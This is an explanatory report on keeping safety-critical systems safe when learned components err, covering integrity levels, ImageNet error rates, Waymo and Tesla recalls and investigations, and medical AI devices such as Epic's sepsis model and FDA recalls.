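# Keeping safety-critical systems safe when their learned components make mistakes

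## What changes when part of a safety-critical system is learned?

A safety-critical system is an engineered system whose failure can physically harm people, property or the environment. Examples include flight controls, anti-lock brakes, ventilators and the emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor. After decades of engineering experience, the best of these systems fail very rarely. In 2022 commercial jet aviation had a fatality risk of 0.11 per million flights. At that rate, according to the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a person could fly every day for about 25,000 years, on average, before being in a fatal accident.

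Some of these systems now contain learned components. A learned component gets its behaviour from an algorithm that fits it to data, rather than from rules written by a person. The usual example is a neural network that finds pedestrians in the image from a car's camera. Engineers use learned components because a car on a public road meets obstacles, weather and other vehicles that nobody mapped or modelled beforehand, and nobody has managed to write rules that recognise a pedestrian in all those conditions. However, learned components make mistakes more often than any safety engineer would accept from a brake valve.

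### Hazards, failures and integrity levels

In safety engineering, harm means injury to people or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm, such as a car moving towards an obstacle it has not detected. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, so engineers can compare the risk of a reactor meltdown with that of a minor car crash. No system has zero risk, so engineers call a system safe when its risk is below the tolerable level, which is what a society accepts in a given context. An airline and an air force may set different levels for the same aircraft.

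This is a narrower idea of safety than the one in public debate about AI. The National Academies use the word only for physical harm and treat it as a subset of "AI safety", which they say also covers trustworthiness, privacy, security, fairness and economic inequality. They add that leaving out those other concerns implies nothing about their urgency. Their list does not include human extinction, which is what some researchers mainly mean by "AI safety".

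Safety engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures. A fault is an abnormal condition in a part, such as a cracked solder joint or a wrong line of code. It can cause an error, which is a wrong value inside the system, such as a speed reading of zero in a moving car. If nothing catches the error, it can cause a failure, which means that the part or the whole system no longer does its job. A fault can exist for years without causing an error, and many errors disappear before they affect anything. A learned component can produce an error without a preceding fault.

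A safety integrity level (SIL) is a graded target for how rarely a safety function may fail. IEC 61508, the general industrial standard, defines four levels and measures failure in two ways. For functions that act only when something goes wrong, such as the emergency shutdown of a chemical plant, it limits the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the function does not work when needed. For functions that run continuously, such as flight control, it limits dangerous failures per hour.

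| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour, continuous use |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

To choose a level, engineers estimate the risk without the protective function and compare it with the tolerable risk. Suppose a vessel would burst once in 10 years without protection, and the operator can tolerate one burst in 5,000 years. The protection has to cut the risk by a factor of 500, so it may fail at most once in 500 demands, which corresponds to SIL 2. The National Academies suggest SIL 1 for traffic lights at a junction and SIL 4 for fly-by-wire flight control.

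Car makers use a variant, the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which runs from A to D. The level depends on how severe the injury would be, how often the car is in the relevant situation, and how well a driver could still control the outcome. In slides on the car standard, the U.S. Department of Transportation counts this approach as a strength because it separates the grading of a hazard from a component's estimated failure rate.

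### Wrong without being broken

Conventional safety engineering deals with random hardware failures, such as a corroded wire or a flipped memory cell, and with design mistakes. Engineers can estimate the rate of hardware failures from field data, and a second copy of the part helps because two copies seldom break in the same hour. A second copy doesn't protect against a design mistake, such as a wrong threshold in the code, because both copies contain it and go wrong in the same circumstances. Engineers guard against these mistakes mainly through careful specification, review and testing.

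For cars, both sources fall under ISO 26262, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standard for functional safety, which means the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electronics. The standard assumes that a function is safe as long as it works as designed. But a driver-assistance system can be unsafe even when all its hardware and software work as designed, so ISO (2022) published a companion standard, ISO 21448, on what it calls functional insufficiency. A component with a functional insufficiency works as built but gives an output that is wrong for the situation. The specification may have a gap, for example because nobody thought of an uncommon road sign, or the technology may be too limited, for example because a sensor's range is too short. ISO 21448 explicitly covers the functional insufficiencies of AI algorithms and leaves random hardware faults and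 design faults to ISO 26262.

The border between the two standards is a little arbitrary. ISO concedes that one could read a functional insufficiency as a design fault, but justifies the second standard because the two problems need different remedies. That argument seems right for learned components. A programmer can correct a wrong threshold once somebody finds it, but a network that misses pedestrians in heavy rain has no single line of code to correct. Its makers can train it on more rain, add a radar, or narrow the car's operational design domain (the conditions for which they intend it) by keeping it off the road in wet weather.

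An example from the standard shows how an insufficiency can lead to an injury. On a motorway, a car's automatic emergency braking system misidentifies a road sign as a vehicle ahead, and the car brakes hard. ISO calls the circumstance that caused the error, perhaps an odd angle of light, the triggering condition. It activates the insufficiency, here poor recognition, and the wrong output becomes hazardous behaviour once the brakes act on it. Harm also requires a further condition, such as a lorry close behind whose driver cannot stop in time. Preventing any one of these steps prevents the injury, and much of the engineering aims to do this.

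There is less guidance outside the car industry. The international committee for AI standards has reviewed the use of machine learning in functional safety. According to the National Academies, the committee acknowledges that many current standards do not directly address machine learning, and that standards in some domains forbid certain uses of it.

### A specification made of examples

Safety engineers traditionally work from a written specification. Each requirement has a matching test, and a reviewer can trace one to the other. The National Academies observe that the specification for a learned component is a set of training examples. People can train a network to recognize pedestrians without ever defining what a pedestrian is. They collect and label images, and an algorithm then adjusts millions or billions of numerical parameters to reduce a loss function, which measures how badly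 the network does on those images.

A safety engineer has little to check a learned component against. Training rarely brings the loss to zero, and even zero loss on the training images would not guarantee good performance on new ones. Statistical theory gives bounds on the loss, but they depend on assumptions that don't hold in practice. Knowing which situations the training data cover would help, but coverage is hard to define for camera images, which have so many dimensions that every image is far from every other. Many projects also reuse data collected for another purpose. A reviewer cannot find the gaps by reading the parameters, as they might by reading a program's code.

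The examples also hide decisions that developers would have had to state in a written specification. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, the standard benchmark for image recognition, which researchers use to score their models. They had expected to fix the guidelines in advance, but had to revise them repeatedly because the annotators kept asking questions such as whether a toy gun is a gun and whether a face in a mirror is a face. About 12% of the original labels were wrong, and 3.8% of the images showed nothing from the benchmark's 1,000 classes. They did not relabel the training images and make no claim about them. But anyone who labels street scenes for a car must answer similar questions, such as whether a man on a billboard is a pedestrian, and whatever the labellers answer becomes the requirement.

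### How large is the gap?

According to the National Academies, the best computer vision algorithm classifies 97.0% of ImageNet images correctly, while a common baseline for a safety-critical system with an algorithmic component is an error rate of 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion. Existing machine learning methods cannot close that gap alone. Engineers therefore have to design systems that reach the target even though the learned component cannot. They might add fault detection, radar and lidar for when the camera fails, or a component that outputs an estimate of its uncertainty about each input.

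The National Academies committee's main finding is that machine learning researchers and safety engineers have different methods, standards and cultures, which they have to reconcile. Machine learning researchers have mostly scored components in isolation, while safety engineers care about the assembled system. One of the committee's findings calls for redesigned components that hold a verified accuracy across their whole operating domain, but the text beneath it accepts that learned components will never be perfect and that system design must allow for this. The second position is safer to build on because it doesn't depend on a future research result.

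Both numbers need some correction. For the 97.0%, the committee cites *EfficientNet* (Tan and Le, 2019), a paper on image classifiers that was six years old when the report came out. *EfficientNet* gives its largest model a top-1 score of 84.3% and a top-5 score of 97.0%. Top-1 scoring counts an answer as right only if the model's first choice matches the label, while top-5 scoring accepts a match with any of its five best guesses. The committee used the top-5 score, which doesn't suit a car, because the car must decide whether to brake without being told which of the five guesses is right. By the top-1 measure, the model was wrong on 15.7% of the images.

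Newer models do better. The best one that Volkov and colleagues tested, EVA-02, had a top-1 accuracy of 91.3% against the old labels and 91.4% against their corrected ones, leaving out images with no valid class. The corrected scoring is also lenient, because it accepts the name of any object in an image that shows several. About one label in eight in the original benchmark is wrong, so it could not have confirmed that a component was 99.9999999% accurate, even if the component was.

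The target of one error in a billion has no unit, and one error in a billion images, hours or demands would be very different targets. The National Academies repeat the comparison in the first chapter of the report, setting a 5% error on ImageNet against failure rates below 10⁻⁹. They link the rate to IEC 61508, again without a unit, but their footnote cites a 2012 paper on image recognition. They also print the target as 99.99999999%, which has one nine too many and would mean a failure rate of 10⁻¹⁰.

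In IEC 61508, 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour is the strict end of SIL 4 for continuous functions. Aviation also uses hourly rates, and the US Federal Aviation Administration's circular on system safety, *AC 25.1309-1B*, has a section on calculating the average probability per flight hour. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains where the aviation figure came from. If aircraft systems caused a tenth of accidents, they caused four per 10 million flight hours, and the objective became fewer than one. A typical large aircraft was assumed to have 100 failure conditions that could each kill, and dividing 10⁻⁷ per hour among them leaves 10⁻⁹ for each. The aviation figure is therefore an hourly limit on one catastrophic failure condition, and nobody derived it as an acceptable error rate for a classifier's individual answers.

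The gap can look enormous or disappear, depending on the unit. Per image, a 3% error rate exceeds 10⁻⁹ by a factor of 30 million. If the 3% is instead treated as the chance that a rarely needed protective function fails on demand, it falls within the band for SIL 1, although that level also requires evidence about the design process that is hard to provide for a learned component. Both comparisons mix different measures, because integrity levels concern only dangerous failures, while a benchmark error rate includes every wrong answer. Some errors are as minor as confusing two nearly identical species of snake, the mistake in one of the ImageNet labels that Volkov and colleagues corrected. Judging how far a learned component falls short therefore requires tracing how its errors affect the rest of the system.

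### A thousand wrong frames an hour

Suppose a car's camera sends 10 frames a second to a network that is wrong on 3% of them. In an hour, the network processes 36,000 frames and gets about 1,080 wrong, an average of one every 3.3 seconds. The car could not complete even a short trip safely if every error caused harm.

Most perception mistakes cause no harm. Many make no difference to the driving, such as labelling a van as a lorry or missing a bin behind a fence. Others occur when nobody is near enough to be hurt. If only one frame is wrong, a car moving at 50 km/h and processing ten frames a second travels just 1.4 metres before the next frame corrects the mistake. Driving software can also track objects over several frames, so that it still plans around a pedestrian it fails to detect in one of them.

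If the network misses the same pedestrian for 20 frames in a row, or two seconds, the car travels 28 metres before it starts to brake. That is twice the roughly 14 metres it needs to stop under firm braking. Tracking objects across frames doesn't help here, because there is no detection to track.

Whether such runs are rare depends on whether the errors are independent. If they were, the chance of nine wrong frames in a row would be 0.03⁹, or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. A run could start on any of 36,000 frames an hour, so there would be roughly 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ runs per hour. That is below the aviation target of one in a billion, so even a mediocre network would meet the target if the system could wait one second for a correct frame.

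Errors in consecutive video frames are correlated, because the frames show almost the same scene and a network with fixed parameters tends to give almost the same output for it. The low sun or unusual coat that caused an error in one frame, which ISO 21448 calls a triggering condition, is still there a tenth of a second later. The 1,080 wrong frames might be 1,080 separate errors of one frame each, or 54 episodes of two seconds each. Accuracy is 97% in both cases, but in the second the car could hit somebody on 54 occasions an hour. A designer needs to know how long errors last and in which conditions they cluster. An ImageNet score measures neither, because the dataset's images are unrelated photographs.

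## How do learned components fail in vehicles?

Cars on public roads provide some evidence of when errors persist and what triggers them. In the United States, a company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which publishes the report. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, filed several reports between December 2025 and November 2026, about school buses, flooded roads and closed freeway lanes. Waymo described in some detail what its cars did but wrote much less about why. It left the form's field for the cause of the defect blank in the school-bus report, the flood report and the first report on closed lanes.

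Driving software usually works in stages. It detects the objects around the car, labels them, predicts where each will go, and then chooses a path and a speed. An error can start at any stage. The software may miss a pedestrian, label a sign as a lorry, or predict that a parked car will stay still when it is about to pull out. It may also choose a bad path or speed even when the earlier stages were correct. The remedy depends on the stage, because more training images might help software that misses pedestrians but would do little for software that detects a hazard and fails to avoid it.

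### Recalling a car without moving it

In an ordinary recall, owners take their cars to a dealer, who replaces a part. Waymo owns its whole fleet and can change the software remotely, so its recalls involve no dealers or letters to owners. The repair can also come before the recall. In the school-bus case, Waymo finished updating its cars on 17 November 2025, decided on 2 December to issue a recall, and filed the report on 10 December.

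At that point, the recall adds a public record and a regulator who can check the remedy. If NHTSA doubts that a remedy worked, it can open a recall query, which may lead it to demand a new or wider recall. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen the checks that drivers were paying attention while using Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. In April 2024, NHTSA opened a query into that update after crashes in cars that already had it.

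Waymo argues that the recall process does not suit software that changes continuously (Wilson, 2026, *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*). It has a point about the paperwork, since a recall notice is of little use once every car has the new software. But fast repairs still need checking, and events have cast doubt on more than one of Waymo's repairs.

### Missing a closed road

The simplest failure is that the system cannot see well enough. In October 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving, which steers and brakes while a human driver is supposed to keep watching. The investigation followed four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. NHTSA wanted to know whether the software could detect when its cameras had a poor view and respond properly.

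In October 2025, NHTSA opened a second Tesla investigation, into cars that ran red lights or drove into the wrong lane. The causes of these failures are harder to identify. Tesla has described recent versions of the software as one neural network that turns camera images into steering and braking. Learning is therefore involved in almost everything the car does, but an investigator may find no separate output that shows whether the car failed to detect the red light or detected it and drove through anyway.

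On 11 April 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a planned freeway construction zone, and five more such events followed on 19 April. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cars did not recognise the signs. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' ability to recognise closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between closure cones into freeway lanes with active construction. SFist's *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (2026) reproduced a post by one rider, who wrote that his car went through the cones, swerved around trucks and sped away from the police. Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles in June.

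Waymo said that in the Bay Area events the software failed to recognise the construction zone (a mislabelling), gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway (a bad decision), or both. A car that steers between cones has probably detected them as objects to avoid, but it may not treat a row of cones as a barrier. If the detector reports each cone separately, the planning software receives a set of small obstacles with gaps wide enough for a car. This is only one plausible reading. The filing neither confirms nor rules it out, and it does not identify which components were learned.

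Twelve of the 13 events happened on two days, five in Phoenix and seven in the Bay Area. Independent errors, spread across a fleet over five weeks, would rarely cluster this way. The cars run the same software, so if one mishandles a closure, the next to arrive is likely to mishandle it too. Safety engineers call this a common-cause failure, meaning that one cause makes several protections, or here several cars, fail at once. A fleet could therefore drive for weeks without an incident and then have seven in a day. Errors are correlated in the same way when a network misses the same pedestrian in 20 consecutive frames, but here the correlation extends across cars.

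The June software recognises construction zones better, ranks them above other freeway hazards, and slows the car when it detects that the car may be in one. The last change is useful because the car can slow down even when the software isn't confident that it has identified a zone. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that has entered a zone. Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June, and at the end of July it announced that freeway service was resuming, starting in Phoenix.

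By November, Waymo's cars were off the freeways again. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* reports that three of them had entered closed construction zones in Burlingame, near San Francisco, on separate occasions. The California Department of Motor Vehicles called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred them from the state's freeways. Waymo then filed another recall, which covers 4,488 vehicles and 11 entries into closed lanes (Hale, 2026, *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*). Waymo had no final remedy when it filed, and said that nobody had been hurt. These entries may have had a different cause from the ones in spring, but the June software had not kept the cars out of closed lanes.

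Waymo filed another recall at the same time, for junctions where a person directs traffic by hand. Engadget links it to a collision involving an officer who was directing traffic. Waymo had updated how its cars respond to such commands earlier that month.

### Predicting what others will do

A car has to act on where other road users will be in a few seconds, so it can identify everything around it correctly and still predict their movements wrongly. In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle, and Waymo's software wrongly predicted the pickup's path from the direction it faced. Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026) lists the resulting recall among Waymo's earlier ones.

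The school-bus recall gives the clearest account of a prediction error because Waymo traced the error to a particular software release. US drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, since children may be crossing. Waymo's cars stopped or began to stop, but some then drove on while the arm was still out.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation. The software has a feature that keeps the car from blocking priority vehicles, including public and school buses. The feature had been in place for some time without causing this problem. A release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle.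 The feature then moved the car on, as designed.

The hazard came from combining a reasonable behavior, getting out of a bus's way, with new predictions that may well have been better on average than the old ones. Predictors of this kind are usually neural networks trained on recorded traffic, so learning probably played a part, although Waymo refers only to a "method". The case shows why testing a learned component on its own isn't enough. A developer could have tested the new predictor on thousands of hours of traffic, found an improvement, and not discovered that another part of the software would react to its predictions by passing a school bus.

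Waymo responded by changing the car's priorities so that staying stopped for a school bus now outranks getting out of another vehicle's way. This is a sensible change because the car's behaviour now depends less on the predictor. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions, and noted that the sensors that detect pedestrians kept working as the cars passed the buses. This second protection mattered, but the safety margin was sometimes small. Austin ISD, the school district in Austin, Texas, described a car that drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

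### Did the school-bus fix work?

The violations continued after Waymo gave assurances about its software updates in a letter of 5 November 2025. Austin ISD had counted 19 violations by the time it wrote to complain, five of them after that letter. Some of the cars involved in those five may not have had the new software yet, because the update took until 17 November to reach the whole fleet. But by mid-January the district's total had reached 24, and the latest violation was only days old, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026).

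The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents independently of NHTSA, has published a preliminary account of that violation, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). According to this account, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus in Austin on 12 January 2026. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

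In that case, a person supplied the wrong label. The software contributed by being uncertain about a bus with strobing red lights in clear daylight, and then by accepting the person's answer. The November update was meant to stop cars from moving off because the software had classified them as being in the way. Even if it did that perfectly, it could still have failed to prevent this case. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

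On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The agency said that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified took place after Waymo finished the update on 17 November 2025. Waymo replied that it has made significant improvements and has had no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. The total number of incidents is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

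Most of the incidents came after the update, but we can't tell much from this about whether they became rarer. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the update was complete. Nearly 51 weeks then passed before the query, perhaps 38 of them during school term. If 60% of the incidents came after the update, the weekly rate in term would still have fallen by almost two-thirds, and by more per mile if the fleet was growing. Waymo's answer is no more conclusive. A citation requires somebody to record the car and decide to fine its owner, so violations could have occurred in a period without citations. The behaviour clearly continued after the update, but the query is not a finding of fault, and NHTSA still has to establish what caused the later incidents.

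### Seeing the hazard and driving on

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down, and drove in. The water swept it into a creek, as Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* reports. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles and wrote in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that on faster roads the car "may slow but not stop" for a flooded lane that may be impassable.

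Perception worked at least partly here, since the car detected water and recognized that it might be too deep. It could hardly have been certain, because a camera captures the surface of a flood and not the road beneath it. The software slowed the car as a compromise between stopping and carrying on. Slowing down often helps, since it gives the car more time and makes any collision less severe, but it helps much less when the car is about to lose its grip on the road. Waymo doesn't say whether the choice came from a trained network or a written threshold. If it came from a threshold, the accident was due to a conventional design mistake rather than a learned component.

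The same day, Waymo applied an interim remedy, which narrowed the operational design domain but left that decision unchanged. It used weather controls and map changes to keep the cars away from fast roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. This is quick, and the right first step when nobody has a better one. But safety then depends on the forecast, and a street can flood before anyone has marked it as dangerous. NHTSA accepted the recall and noted that Waymo must file an amended report describing the actual remedy.

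One month later, on 20 May, heavy rain fell on Atlanta and another empty Waymo car got stuck in a flooded street for about an hour. *Waymo expands pause to four cities as robotaxis keep driving into floods* (O'Kane, 2026) quotes Waymo's statement that the car "encountered a flooded road and stopped". A passenger in a different car told a local television station that it slowed less than she expected before it hit a pool of water (The Washington Times, 2026). Waymo had no reliable way to make its cars stop at deep water, so it suspended service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston, and then in Nashville. Service in San Antonio had been paused since late April, which brought the total to six cities, according to the Miami Herald's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents*.

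A collision in Santa Monica, California, raises a question about a driverless car's decisions. On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a child who ran into the street from behind a double-parked SUV, causing minor injuries. The collision happened within two blocks of an elementary school at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026).

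Waymo said that its car detected the child as soon as the child emerged and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. According to the company's own model, an attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the child at about 14 mph. If these figures are right, the car reacted very well. Impact energy rises with the square of speed, so it would have been more than five times as high at 14 mph as at 6 mph.

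NHTSA is asking whether the car should have been going 17 mph there at all. By Waymo's figures, the car braked from 17 mph to 6 mph before it hit the child. Braking distance depends on the square of speed, so the same braking over the same distance would have stopped a car going just under 16 mph (17² − 6² = 253, or about 15.9²). A driver who saw the school traffic and slowed by 2 mph might not have touched the child. Waymo's comparison covers how quickly a driver would react once the child appears, but not how cautiously a driver would have approached.

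Neither Waymo's figures nor NHTSA's summary indicates an error by a learned component. The car could not see a child behind an SUV, even with a better detector, but it could infer from the surroundings that a child might be there. Designers can have a car learn that kind of caution from data or give it a written speed rule for school zones.

### Why recalls do not give a failure rate

The number of vehicles in a software recall is the number that ran the software, so it doesn't measure how often the software failed. In its reports on school buses, floods and construction zones, Waymo said that 100% of the recalled vehicles had the defect. Every copy of the software has the same flaw, but it affects a car's driving only in certain conditions. The flood recall covered 3,791 vehicles, but its chronology describes one event.

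The number of incidents is not much better, because it depends on how closely the cars are monitored. The bus in the NTSB's account had stop-arm cameras that recorded every vehicle that passed. A district without such cameras would have reported fewer violations by the same cars. NHTSA began its first school-bus investigation because of media reports about one car in Atlanta. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), it reasoned that there had probably been other incidents, since Waymo's fleet was covering about two million miles a week.

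Miles are also the wrong denominator for the rate of a failure that can occur only near a stopped school bus. Austin ISD recorded thousands of stop-arm violations in the same school year, the vast majority by human drivers, according to School Bus Fleet, a trade magazine. That doesn't show that Waymo's cars are safer than people around buses, because Austin has far more human drivers. A fair comparison would need to count how many stopped buses each group encountered. Studies that compare crashes per mile with human drivers' rates avoid some of these problems, but they would not reveal a fault that has so far caused no crashes.

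Human monitors also make crash counts harder to interpret. NHTSA is investigating Avride, another developer of self-driving cars, over 16 crashes, all with a human monitor in the car. The total leaves out any crash a monitor prevented, so it doesn't measure how often the software would have crashed on its own or how much the monitors helped.

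## How do learned components fail in medical devices?

Most learned components in medicine mark a suspicious area on a scan or raise an alarm, and a clinician decides what to do. Radiology accounts for 78% of the AI-enabled devices on the US market, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. A wrong output can still injure a patient, who may go without treatment or get treatment they don't need. If software misses a tumour, the error may go unnoticed for months because the screen looks the same as it does for a healthy patient.

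### Unfamiliar patients, shortcuts and drift

A learned component is most reliable when the data it receives resemble its training data. A difference between the two is called a distribution shift, and such shifts are common in hospitals. A hospital's scanners may be a different make from those that produced the training images, or its patients may be older. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, says in *Methods and Tools for Effective Postmarket Monitoring* that equipment, protocols and patient populations vary between sites and change over time, and that data unlike anything in training can lead to unexpected outputs. A device could abstain in such cases, but it would first have to recognise them.

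A component can also learn a shortcut, a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data but is not a sign of the disease. Suppose a hospital X-rays its sickest patients in bed with a portable machine. A network trained on those images could score well by recognising which ones came from the portable machine, but it would fail at a hospital that uses portable machines for everyone.

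The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model had a similar weakness. It predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, partly from whether the patient was getting antibiotics. Antibiotic use is a good predictor in old records, but a doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so the warning comes too late to help. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) name this input as one possible reason for the model's poor results outside Epic's own tests.

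Drift is a distribution shift that builds up slowly at one site. The hospital replaces a scanner or starts to treat different patients, and accuracy falls without a sudden failure. The device can also cause drift. If its alarm prompts doctors to order tests earlier, the new records differ from those the model learned from.

### When most alarms are false

A device can keep exactly the error rates it had in testing and still give mostly false alarms. Suppose it detects 90% of patients who have a disease (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 90% of those who don't (its specificity). If 1% of patients have the disease, 10,000 patients give these results:

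| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 patients with the disease | 90 | 10 |
| 9,900 patients without it | 990 | 8,910 |

Only 90 of the 1,080 alarms, about 8%, are true. For sensitivity *s*, specificity *c* and prevalence *p*, the share of true alarms is *sp* / (*sp* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*)). If the maker had tested the same device on scans in which half the patients were ill, 90% of the alarms would have been true, only because the prevalence was higher. To make half the alarms true at 1% prevalence, the maker would have to raise the specificity to about 99.1%.

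Such a device may still be useful. A patient's estimated chance of having the disease rises from 1% to 8% after an alarm, and falls to about 0.1% if there is no alarm. An alarm is helpful if the next step is a cheap blood test, but much less so if it is surgery. The device also helps only if staff keep responding to alarms when 11 are false for every true one.

Real figures can be close to this. Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, ran the second version of Epic's model on its patients without showing clinicians the scores. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, analysed 198,494 hospital visits, of which 2.9% involved sepsis. At a threshold that balanced missed cases against false alarms, the model caught 82.4% of the cases, and 11.4% of its alarms were correct.

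That percentage also depends on the definition of sepsis. Fewer than half as many cases met the definition used for US hospitals' quality reports, and only 6.8% of alarms were true under that definition.

### A sepsis model in hundreds of hospitals

Epic Systems, which supplies patient-record software, released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In 2021 Andrew Wong and other researchers independently measured its AUC, the probability that it gives a higher score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't. Random guessing would score 0.5. The model scored 0.63, caught 33% of sepsis cases, and was right in 12% of its alarms, according to *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the AUC ranged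 from 0.47 to 0.83 across several outside tests.

Those results are for an older version of Epic's product. In 2022 the company released a second version, which uses a different kind of model and lets each hospital tune it on its own past patients. Wong and others then tested both versions at four US health systems, on 227,091 hospital visits. The new version had an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one, and did better at every site. But its results differed widely between sites. When the researchers set the threshold at each site so that the new version caught 60% of the cases, between 13% and 26% of its alarms were true. The threshold needed to do this ranged from 14 to 37. If the site at 14 had used the threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer cases, even though both sites had tuned the model on their own patients.

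The 60% figure also excludes patients who met the criteria for sepsis in the first hour without a blood count, because Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores in that hour if a blood count isn't available yet. At the University of Michigan, this removed 30% of all sepsis cases. If those patients count as missed, the model caught about 42% of cases there.

Both studies identify sepsis only through what clinicians did, such as ordering cultures and antibiotics, so a case that nobody suspected or treated doesn't count as a miss. In the four-site study, clinicians also saw the alarms, which may have changed what they ordered. Dutta's team avoided this by hiding the scores. Their AUC was 0.89, but it fell to 0.75 when they used only scores from before the first order for lactate, a blood test that doctors use when they suspect sepsis. Some of the new model's accuracy therefore still seems to come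 from scores produced after a doctor has become suspicious. The team found no drift, though they looked at less than six months.

Neither study tested whether fewer patients died. According to Epic's figures from August 2025, 95 health care organisations, with 731 hospitals, used the better second version, but more than 100 organisations still used the first.

### Clearance without a trial

A US company can sell most AI-enabled devices without testing them on patients first. The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk, and most AI-enabled ones are in the middle class. Their makers usually apply through the 510(k) route, which requires them to show that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. The comparison covers intended use, technology and performance tests (Congressional Research Service, *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, 2026). High-risk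 devices need clinical evidence and full approval. A novel device of low or moderate risk has no equivalent for comparison, so its maker must show independently that it is safe and effective.

Under 510(k), the maker can submit results on stored scans instead of running a prospective study, which would follow patients while clinicians use the device. Stored scans work as well as new ones for testing whether software can detect a fracture. They are less informative about how clinicians will respond to the output or whether the software will stay accurate at a hospital that supplied no data. The older device used to show equivalence may also have had no learned component, or little clinical evidence of its own, in which case the same gap in evidence carries over to later devices cleared as equivalent.

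US law exempts software from FDA review if it gives clinicians recommendations, lets them independently review the basis for those recommendations, and meets certain other criteria. The FDA's list of AI-enabled devices therefore doesn't cover every learned component in a hospital.

### What recalls can show

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that devices with no reported clinical validation were more likely to be recalled, as one might expect if thin evidence before sale lets bad devices through. They matched the 950 devices on the FDA's list to its recall database in November 2024 and linked 60 of them to 182 recall events, 109 of which were for diagnostic or measurement errors. As with cars, a recall may mean only that the maker corrects the product. Devices with no reported validation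 had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for the type of company, the medical specialty and whether the FDA had cleared the device since 2020.

The 182 events are only a rough guide to the number of algorithm errors. The researchers counted every pairing of a recall number with a device, so one fault could count several times. They took the causes from the manufacturers, and a measurement error can come from a bad sensor or a bad model. Another 27 events involved physical or biochemical hazards. The count could also be too low, because it leaves out software updates that the manufacturer didn't label as recalls.

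Of the recall events for AI-enabled devices, 43.4% came within a year of clearance, about double the figure for all 510(k) devices. These figures measure when recalls happened, not how often makers recall devices. The share of early recalls is also higher because many devices on the list were new, and their later recalls hadn't had time to happen.

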